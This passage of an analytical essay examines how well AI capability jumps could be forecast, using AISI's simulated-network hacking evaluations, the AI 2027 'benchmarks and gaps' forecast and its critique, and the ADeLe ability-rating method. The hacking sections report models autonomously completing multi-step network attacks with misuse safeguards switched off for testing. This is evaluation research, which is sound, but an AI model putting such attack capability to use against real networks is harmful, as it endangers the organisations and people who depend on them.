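Before April, benchmarks partly tracked the ability to exploit flaws separately from the ability to find them. CyberGym describes the flaw in advance, so a low score on it cannot come from a failure to find one. In most hacking competitions, including those behind Cybench, a model has to both find the flaw and exploit it, so a low score could come from failing at either. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still had room for improvement. A forecaster could therefore have named both abilities but tracked only exploitation, and models were already scoring near the maximum on the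 tests available for it.

### Steps through a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured partial progress more directly. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Testers count the steps a model completes, so even a model that never finishes gets a score. By 23 March 2026, AISI had published tests of seven models on this network and a second network, so the method was public before Anthropic's announcement.

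In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Did Opus 4.6's average suggest that a complete attack was close?

Ord's original rule for agents, with the same chance p of completing every step and one failure ending the attempt, gives a first estimate:

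average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

chance of finishing = p³²

An average of 16 steps implies that p is about 0.953, which gives a 22% chance of finishing. A forecaster using this rule would have expected Opus 4.6 to complete about two attacks in ten, and would have been mildly surprised to see none, which would happen about 9% of the time. For Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, the rule gives a 46% chance of finishing, and the actual share was 30%. Even with this crude rule, a forecaster could have seen in February that a complete attack was possible, and in this sense could have used the step counts as a warning.

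The same figures are also what we would expect if the network had a hard stretch near the middle that Opus 4.6 could not get through and Mythos Preview sometimes could. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6's 16. Most of the rise in the average therefore came from the three complete attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, and an average doesn't show where each attempt stopped.

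### One hard step

A single hard step can keep an attack's overall success rate near zero even when the average success rate across its steps is high. The table uses invented numbers for an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed, and assumes that the steps are independent.

| Chance of completing each step | Average of the ten steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 98%, one at 1% | 88.3% | 0.8% |
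| All ten at 88.3% | 88.3% | 29% |
| Nine steps at 98%, one at 90% | 97.2% | 75% |
| All ten at 97.2% | 97.2% | 75% |

With an average success rate of 88.3% per step, a model's chance of finishing the attack is about 29% if the steps are equally hard, but it could be less than 1% if one step is much harder than the rest. Once the model can do the hard step, the two cases look the same. Someone who analyses the attack afterwards can then use the average to describe the improvement as gradual, though that average would have been badly misleading beforehand.

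In a real chain the problem is worse, because a model that is stuck never attempts the later steps. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. A newer version then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The earlier failures gave testers almost no information about the industrial part. They could have learned something about it by starting the model beyond the point where it got stuck.

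Scores on isolated skills do not solve this problem either. AISI also sets capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises that each test a specific hacking skill, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level ones. If it had a 73% chance of passing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, its chance of completing them all would be about 1 in 24,000, but it actually finished three times in ten. Most of the steps must therefore be much easier than an expert challenge. A forecaster would have needed to know how hard each step was compared with the challenges, especially the hardest step.

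AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. With a higher limit, an earlier model might have been the first to complete the attack, so anyone forecasting the first complete attack has to specify the token limit as well as the model.

### The hardest network

In April, AISI wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish the best models. It spent the following months building harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

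AISI tested three OpenAI models. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These successes are unlikely to be luck, because a model with an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt would succeed in all 12 only about 7% of the time.

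The typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several conditions that made the task easier than attacking a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
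- AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they did not first have to break into the outer machines.

The last condition matters most for an explanation based on steps, because it may have removed a whole stage of the attack. But it explains the difference between the models poorly, because the error was in the network itself and was presumably also there for GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt.

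Improvement was more gradual on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives success rates on multi-step attack scenarios of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, the rate rose from 15% to 30% at medium difficulty and from 17% to 39% at hard difficulty. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had some of the relevant ability, although it had no successes on AISI's network.

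This supports the bottleneck explanation but doesn't identify the bottleneck. AISI says the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier networks. The ability to do original security research is therefore a good candidate for the missing component. But the earlier networks all had a planted weakness, so a model could finish them without doing any research, and testers would have learned little about its research ability. Designers also can't list the steps beforehand for a network with no planted route, so the method that gave some warning in April was much harder to apply here.

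### What people expected

AISI had published estimates of the general trend in hacking ability, using an 80% time horizon like METR's. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months for hacking tasks, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length in a year, and at the second, to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

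These estimates were testable and turned out to be wrong, but they were not forecasts of a complete attack on either network. AISI based the February figure on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on The Last Ones. A forecaster would also have needed a way to convert task length into the probability of finishing 32 linked steps.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, on the December result: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." De Zoete wrote this after seeing the result, so he was recalling an expectation rather than citing a recorded forecast. But hindsight bias usually makes people remember a result as more expected than it was, so his admission of surprise is more believable. AISI had also spent five months on the network, and its staff knew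 better than anyone else how difficult it was meant to be.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The warning was useful to anyone preparing defences, and the December result supports it. But OpenAI based the warning on preliminary tests of Astra, so it does not show that anyone could have predicted the ability from GPT-5.6 Sol.

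Some people were also alarmed earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated hacking skills in 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable advance in February 2026. Both points fit the step counts, but IAPS made them after the April announcement, when it was clear which earlier results to mention.

### The four questions

AISI had named the components of The Last Ones before the jump, because it designed the attack as 32 steps. It measured earlier models on these steps and published the results before Mythos Preview appeared. Few real tasks come with such a complete list. For the hardest network, the important component was probably original security research, which AISI described after watching models succeed. Irregular's challenges measured something similar on GPT-5.6 Sol, but no one had shown how scores on them related to success on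 AISI's network.

The rule for finishing The Last Ones was also fixed, because every step had to succeed. A forecast would still have needed an assumption about how difficulty varied between steps. Assuming equal difficulty would have given a roughly correct warning in this case, but a single hard step could have made the warning wrong by months. Testers would also need to check whether step counts give false alarms.

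AISI's published trend was testable, and it underestimated how fast hacking ability would improve. The step counts could have supported a more specific forecast in March 2026, such as a probability that the next major model would finish within 100 million tokens. By December, AISI had better tests and eight more months of results, but the outcome still surprised it.

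## The list of missing skills in AI 2027

AISI could list the 32 steps of its simulated attack because it had designed them. In April 2025, forecasters at the AI Futures Project tried to list the skills AI still lacked for a real job, programming at a leading AI company, before any system could do it. The list was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters put the skills in order, assigned each a number of months, and gave a rule for adding up the months. Among these cases, theirs is the most complete breakdown made in advance.

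*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tries to predict when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Their preferred method, called "benchmarks and gaps", works as follows.

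1. Estimate when agents will score 1.5 on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, which is about what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The forecasters call this saturation.
2. List what would still separate such an agent from a superhuman coder. Define a milestone for each gap that is strictly harder than the one before.
3. Estimate how many months it would take to get from each milestone to the next at the 2024 pace of AI progress.
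4. Pick a random length for each gap from the forecaster's range, add the lengths up, and shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Repeat this many times to get a range of dates.

The table gives the median estimates in months, with Lifland's 80% intervals. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What an agent must do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
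|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects, with tests supplied, 80% of the time | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in software with over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
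| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |

Except for the time horizon, each range follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve whose median is the square root of the product of its bounds. For feedback loops, the median is √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months, but the long upper tail would raise the average gap in Lifland's simulation to about 21 months. The gap lengths also have a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap is long, the others probably will be too.

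The medians add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasters roughly agreed on when RE-Bench would be saturated, so much of their disagreement was about the gaps. They all used the same list of missing skills, but their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027, 2028 and 2032.

### Where the months came from

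Lifland's estimate for feedback loops shows how much judgement went into these figures. An agent working on RE-Bench can check its score at any time, so it can make many attempts and keep the best. Real projects seldom provide such a score. Lifland reasoned in three steps:

- Without the ability to pick the best attempt, agents would need another 1 to 18 months of progress to do as well.
- This is only 5–50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the figure should be 2 to 20 times as large. (The published text gives 2 to 10, but the final result matches 20.)
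- Agents that had passed the earlier milestones would already have covered 50–90% of the distance, so only a tenth to a half of it would remain.

Taking the middle of each range gives 4.2 × 6.3 × 0.22, or about 6 months. Without the last step, the answer would be 27 months.

Jurkovic reasoned similarly and arrived at roughly 6 to 12 months, but gave a median of 3 months and called the number mostly an intuitive guess. FutureSearch's published reasons for its "other gaps" estimate repeat its reasons for feedback loops word for word, perhaps because of a copying mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their "other gaps" estimates beyond the need to allow for unknown unknowns.

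### The critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It covers both this method and a simpler one that only extended the trend in METR's time horizons.

The forecasters had fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, which pointed to saturation in 2026. They set the curve's ceiling at about 2.0 by judgement. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the current score and never reached 1.5. Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense because known solutions already scored 1.0. He was right, but this also means that the data could not determine the ceiling. The simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates instead of the curve, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

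Titotal objected that the gaps themselves were guesses about a technology that did not exist, so nobody could validate them. Lifland's estimate of the engineering complexity gap was also inconsistent with one version of the simulation. He assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months, but in that version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so by that stage a doubling would take little more than a month.

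That accelerating trend was itself a major target. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together take:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters had given this version a probability of 40–45%. In December 2025, AI Futures Project defended it in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group argued that doublings get easier as the horizon grows, so anyone who starts with a shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. It conceded that its original case for the curve was underdeveloped.

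The mistake that most affected the forecast was in the simulation's code, not in the list of missing skills. The simulation multiplies the pace of AI progress by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland intended the factor to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but a programming error made it 3.06. titotal spotted a problem by running the simulation backwards, which implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at only 0.6 times its 2024 pace. Correcting the error delayed the median date in the simpler forecast by about nine months. Together with other corrections, many of them prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

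According to titotal, removing AI's speed-up of research from the gaps forecast would have moved Lifland's median date by four years. An accurate list of missing skills could therefore still have led to a badly wrong date if the assumed speed-up was wrong.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but rejected the view that the forecast was too speculative to be worth publishing. It argued that people have to make plans that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of making a forecast, but it gives no reason to trust the particular gap lengths. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

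The group also basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench stage had no point, and dropped it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier forecast, came out on 31 December and gave a median date of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Most of the delay came from changes to the model, especially in how it represents AI speeding up research, rather than from new evidence about AI. The new model extrapolates time horizons and can add one further gap, which it does not divide into skills.

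*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves further away from the list. Its favoured measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would require an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation extrapolates a trend and requires no list of skills.

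### Grading the pace

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. In July, they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put it at about 75%. The later timelines update gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

The averaging method affected the result about as much as the new data did. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

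Lifland and Kokotajlo graded benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the effect of AI on research speed. None of the results they discuss is one of the seven gap milestones. Time horizons come closest, because the forecasters used them to calculate how long the first gap would last. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the pace of *AI 2027*. This supports the forecast trend, but it doesn't show that agents could complete the month-long projects in the first milestone.

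It was also too early to assess the gaps, because the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13 and the forecasters start counting gaps at a score of 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that no existing benchmark could show whether agents had passed the later milestones, because agents would already have saturated the relevant ones.

The overall pace of progress can't show whether the list named the right skills. Suppose parallel projects and specialisation took no extra time, but an unlisted skill took 3.1 months. The total would still match the sum of Lifland's medians, even though two items on the list were wrong and one was missing. Equally, if progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace, the list could still be perfect, with every gap taking a third longer than expected.

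In METR's November 2026 update, models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement, which is roughly the weakness the forecasters called feedback loops. This is some indirect evidence for one item on the list, but it does not show how long the gap will last or whether it will be among the final obstacles.

*Comments on AI 2027* argues that lists of missing skills have a poor record because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover more gaps after AI has crossed the original ones. A reply in the same discussion says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but accepts chess as a warning, since people once thought mastering it would require general intelligence. Missing a gap can make a forecast too early, but a list can also make a forecast too late. Litt lost a bet on mathematics because some abilities that models seemed to lack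 turned out to be unnecessary.

### When splitting a judgement helps

Psychologists have studied whether people estimate an unknown quantity better by splitting it into parts. For example, someone could estimate how many letters a country posts in a year by multiplying its population by the number of letters posted per person. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this method on ten problems, using 1,078 estimates from 280 participants. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more familiar quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

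Suppose a quantity is the product of three factors, and people's estimate of each is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. This is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 2. If all three errors go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 8.

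The arrival date of a superhuman coder is uncertain enough to make splitting the forecast worth trying. But splitting only helps if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and most of the gaps were not. The upper end of Lifland's range is 56 times the lower end for feedback loops, and 48 times for cost and speed. Independent errors would partly cancel when the gaps are added, as they do when estimates are multiplied, but the correlation of 0.7 means the forecasters expected less cancelling.

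The way a list divides things up also affects people's estimates. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming the parts brings to mind possibilities that people otherwise overlook.

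Similarly, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) found in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* that people predicted a task would take longer after listing its components. This can be a useful correction, because people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. But it also means that a forecaster could lengthen a forecast just by dividing one gap into three. Lifland's original gaps forecast had a median of December 2028, 16 months later than his simpler forecast, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell how much of those 16 months came from naming the gaps.

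Catch-all items tend to have the opposite problem, because people underestimate them. In a 1978 study of fault trees, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the lists left out several major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" much less than they should have. The last row of the gap table may be too low for the same reason. Lifland did make a further allowance outside the model, and his overall median was 2030. In December 2025, he wrote that 2030 now looked more right than the model's 2028.

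### Seven steps at 80%

Lists of required steps can also make an event look less likely than it is. In what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", someone lists many stages that an event must go through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky thinks people who do this forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip some stages.

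One of Yudkowsky's examples is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and surviving the early stages had made the later ones much easier. A single result can't prove that 2% was too low, but the forecast needed to account for this dependence between stages.

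Suppose a capability requires seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If they are independent:

0.8⁷ = 0.21

Now suppose the steps depend on a common factor, such as whether a new training method works. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 65% chance. The average for a single step is still 80%, but the chance that all seven succeed is:

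0.5 × 0.95⁷ + 0.5 × 0.65⁷ = 0.37

If the outcomes of the steps had a correlation of 0.7, like the gap lengths in *AI 2027*, the same kind of simulation would give about a 55% chance that all seven succeed. If all seven always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80%. The forecast can therefore vary widely even when the steps and their individual probabilities stay the same.

Lifland and Jurkovic's method avoids the original form of the fallacy because it adds up durations, and no gap can block progress forever. But they still had to allow for earlier successes, and when Lifland did so in the last step of the estimate for feedback loops, it fell from 27 months to 6. Yudkowsky's warning is useful for checking such estimates, but it does not show that every long list of obstacles is too pessimistic. Some tasks have many separate requirements, and Todd's forecast for open mathematical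 problems listed only two abilities and was wrong.

### The four questions

The forecasters named six specific gaps and one catch-all before any system had crossed them. Testers could already measure some of the underlying abilities in 2025. METR had data on agents' time horizons, cost and speed, and separate results for messier tasks with less clear feedback. But nobody had tests for most of the milestones, and the forecasters' estimates relied on long chains of guesses to connect those milestones to existing data.

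The rule for combining the gaps was unusually explicit. It added them together, with a correlation of 0.7 between them, and the code was public. But Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and the group replaced it in December. The forecast could in principle have failed, but Lifland's original 80% interval for a superhuman coder ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, so few results would have counted strongly against it. The predictions for individual gaps were more specific, but no one has scored them.

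Even an unscored list lets readers check things they could not check in an explanation written afterwards. They can count the adjustable numbers, as Hitchcock and Sober's guard against overfitting requires. They can run the code with other values, as titotal did, and find errors the forecasters missed. They can also see items that turn out not to matter, which someone explaining a success afterwards would have no reason to mention.

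If a superhuman coder arrives and someone says the last obstacle was working without clear feedback, forecasters will already have named that gap in the April 2025 list, with estimates of its length ranging from 3 to 18 months. The list has no separate gap for long-term memory, if that turns out to be the explanation. FutureSearch mentioned memory only in its reasons for the lengths of the feedback-loops gap and the catch-all gap.

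## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

The *AI 2027* forecasters listed the skills AI still lacked for a single job, and nobody had tests for most of them. A more general approach is to rate every task and every model on the same list of abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) does this using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A later version in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) has almost identical headline results and many extra checks.

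### From written rubrics to a prediction

The method has four steps.

1. Write a rubric for each ability. There are 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks at every level. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
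2. Rate every question. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. Draw a success curve for each of a model's abilities. For each level of an ability, use only questions that demand no higher level of anything else. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. Train a predictor for each model. It takes a question's 19 numbers and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

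The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest got 10% of the questions right and the best, OpenAI's o1, got 84%.

Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, an ability score does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model got 62% of one set of natural science questions right, which gave it an ability score of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would stay the same.

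Five people also rated a sample of questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on shared ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with those was 0.86. Individual ratings can still differ widely. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4.

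### An invented question

The following question and its ratings are invented to illustrate the method. "A bakery sells more bread on days when it plays music, but it plays music only on Saturdays. Plan a test that would show whether the music makes a difference."

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and abstraction | 2 | It takes a simple hypothesis based on a few observations |
| Critical thinking | 4 | The rubric's examples at this level include planning a fair comparison of two teaching methods |
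| Knowing what one does not know | 2 | It takes a little thought to see that the existing sales records cannot settle the matter |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 3 | Secondary school statistics is enough |
| Time needed | 2 | It takes a few minutes (level 5 starts at about 16 hours, and each level is roughly ten times the one before) |

Another rater might give critical thinking a 3, since a bakery is simpler than a school.

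Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that combines abilities and demands without training a predictor. For each scale, it calculates:

match = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

In one version, the prediction is the geometric mean of the matches, which for five scales is the fifth root of their product. The full formula uses all 18 scales and a term for guessing. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in critical thinking and 4 in everything else. Its matches are 0.88, 0.12, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.88, so the formula gives it a 57% chance of success. But if nobody can answer the question without critical thinking, the chance should be no higher than 12%.

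Using more scales makes this problem worse. If a model is two levels above the demand on 17 scales and five levels below it on the last, the geometric mean is still 67%. A forecaster using this formula would miss the kind of bottleneck that can hold up an attack on a computer network. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues attribute an example failure to a single insufficient ability, which is closer to taking the lowest match than the average. Their trained predictor can learn such a cutoff, but only from the model's own successes and failures.

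### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

The main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
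|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only unusualness, time needed and difficulty of guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

These predictions are much better than people's, according to Zhou and colleagues, who cite a study by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's answers only slightly better than chance. The predicted probabilities are also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

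Splitting difficulty into separate abilities helps less on new benchmarks, where a forecaster most needs the help. The full set of ratings beats a single difficulty rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. For two of the four DeepSeek models, the single rating did slightly better on new benchmarks. Much of the method's predictive power on an unfamiliar test may therefore come from how hard the test is overall.

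Zhou and colleagues think accuracy falls on new benchmarks mainly because 20 benchmarks do not cover enough combinations of demands and include too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. They expect a broader collection to raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks. This is reasonable, but accuracy would also fall if the new benchmarks required an ability missing from the list.

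Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and comes from familiar tasks. The AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

The results do not depend much on using GPT-4o as the rater. When the team used DeepSeek-V3 instead, AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74. The same researchers ran this check, so it is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

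### Models that do not exist yet

Each model's predictor is trained on that model's answers, so it cannot predict how an untested model will perform. To foresee a capability jump, a forecaster would also have to predict how much each ability will grow.

If such predictions were available, the scales could explain a jump much as Barak's hurdle does. Suppose most of a benchmark's questions demand level 4 of one ability, and models gain one level a year. Scores will rise fastest around the time models reach level 4. The steeper the success curve, the more sudden the rise looks. With the formula above, a rise from 12% to 88% takes four years, but with a curve three times as steep it takes 16 months.

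Zhou and colleagues use this idea to explain results on OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. One DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easier half and 13.3% on the harder half. By their ratings, the harder half contains more problems at level 4 for reasoning. That level is around the model's ability, where its success curve is steepest. They suggest that so-called emergent abilities come from where a test's questions fall on such a curve. The scales existed before they rated these problems, so their explanation is less flexible than one whose abilities were chosen to fit the results. But OlymMATH's creators had already published the scores, and the explanation covers a gap between two sets of problems rather than a jump between two models.

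*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, provides some of the missing growth rates. It combines the scales into ten groups and plots the scores of 21 models by release date. For each group, it fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The lines fit well for every group except attention. Extending them would give a forecast for each ability, but their fit to past models does not test those forecasts.

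The best models' scores are also less certain than they look. The record holders score above 5 in every group, but the collection has no questions rated above 5, so their scores come from extending the success curve past the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give that assumption half the total weight when fitting the curve. A score of 7 therefore depends partly on this choice. The post also has no data on Anthropic's Claude models, and it includes a warning that a straight line cannot capture a change in the pace of progress.

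A forecaster would also have to decide which trend to extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues found that abilities increased little between the second-largest and largest Llama models, although the largest has more than four times as many parameters. Extending the trend by model size suggests a slowdown, but the trend by release date shows none, probably because newer models also benefit from better training methods.

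### Scoring progress by milestones

Google DeepMind divided tasks differently in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, using a method called milestone scoring. Testers mark intermediate points in a task beforehand and give an AI agent credit for each one it reaches. The AI Security Institute later counted steps on its simulated networks in much the same way. If the task is to run a program on a rented server, for example, renting the server could be one milestone.

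Milestones show how far an agent gets in a task and where it stops, which a rating of the whole task cannot do. But each milestone is specific to one task. Knowing that an agent can rent a server does not show how well it would write a legal brief, whereas demand scales are meant to apply to both. Milestones also assume a particular route, so an agent that solves the task another way may miss some of them.

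A developer can treat partial progress as a warning without forecasting a date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with the company's "Critical Capability Levels", which are thresholds for serious risk. The model reached none of them, but its ability to help with hacking had risen enough for Google to plan more frequent tests and speed up work on safeguards. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. Google's extra caution was sensible, but its test results did not indicate how soon a model would be able to do this.

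### Are these the right abilities?

People who write rubrics have often seen models fail, and they may turn those failures into categories. The core of Zhou and colleagues' list is less open to this objection than most. They adapted it from 14 capabilities that one of them, José Hernández-Orallo, and a colleague set out in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. That earlier list drew on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI. However, the team added the scales for knowledge, unusual questions, time and guessing when problems with language model benchmarks were already well known. The unusualness scale, for instance, is meant to account for models having seen a question during training.

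Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, relied much more on known failures. They listed skills for a harder successor to part of BIG-bench, including reasoning against a strong prior belief and solving several problems fused into one. They cited earlier reports of models doing unexpectedly badly at both. They then made each task harder until two reference models scored below 70%. This is a good way to build a difficult test, but it skews the test towards the weaknesses of those two models.

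The same project shows how people can misjudge the ability a task requires. The researchers tried to make a logic task harder by using much longer expressions made of "true", "false", "and" and "or". One reference model did well at every length because it used Python to evaluate the expressions. A rater who judged the task by the reasoning a person needs would have overestimated its demands on this model.

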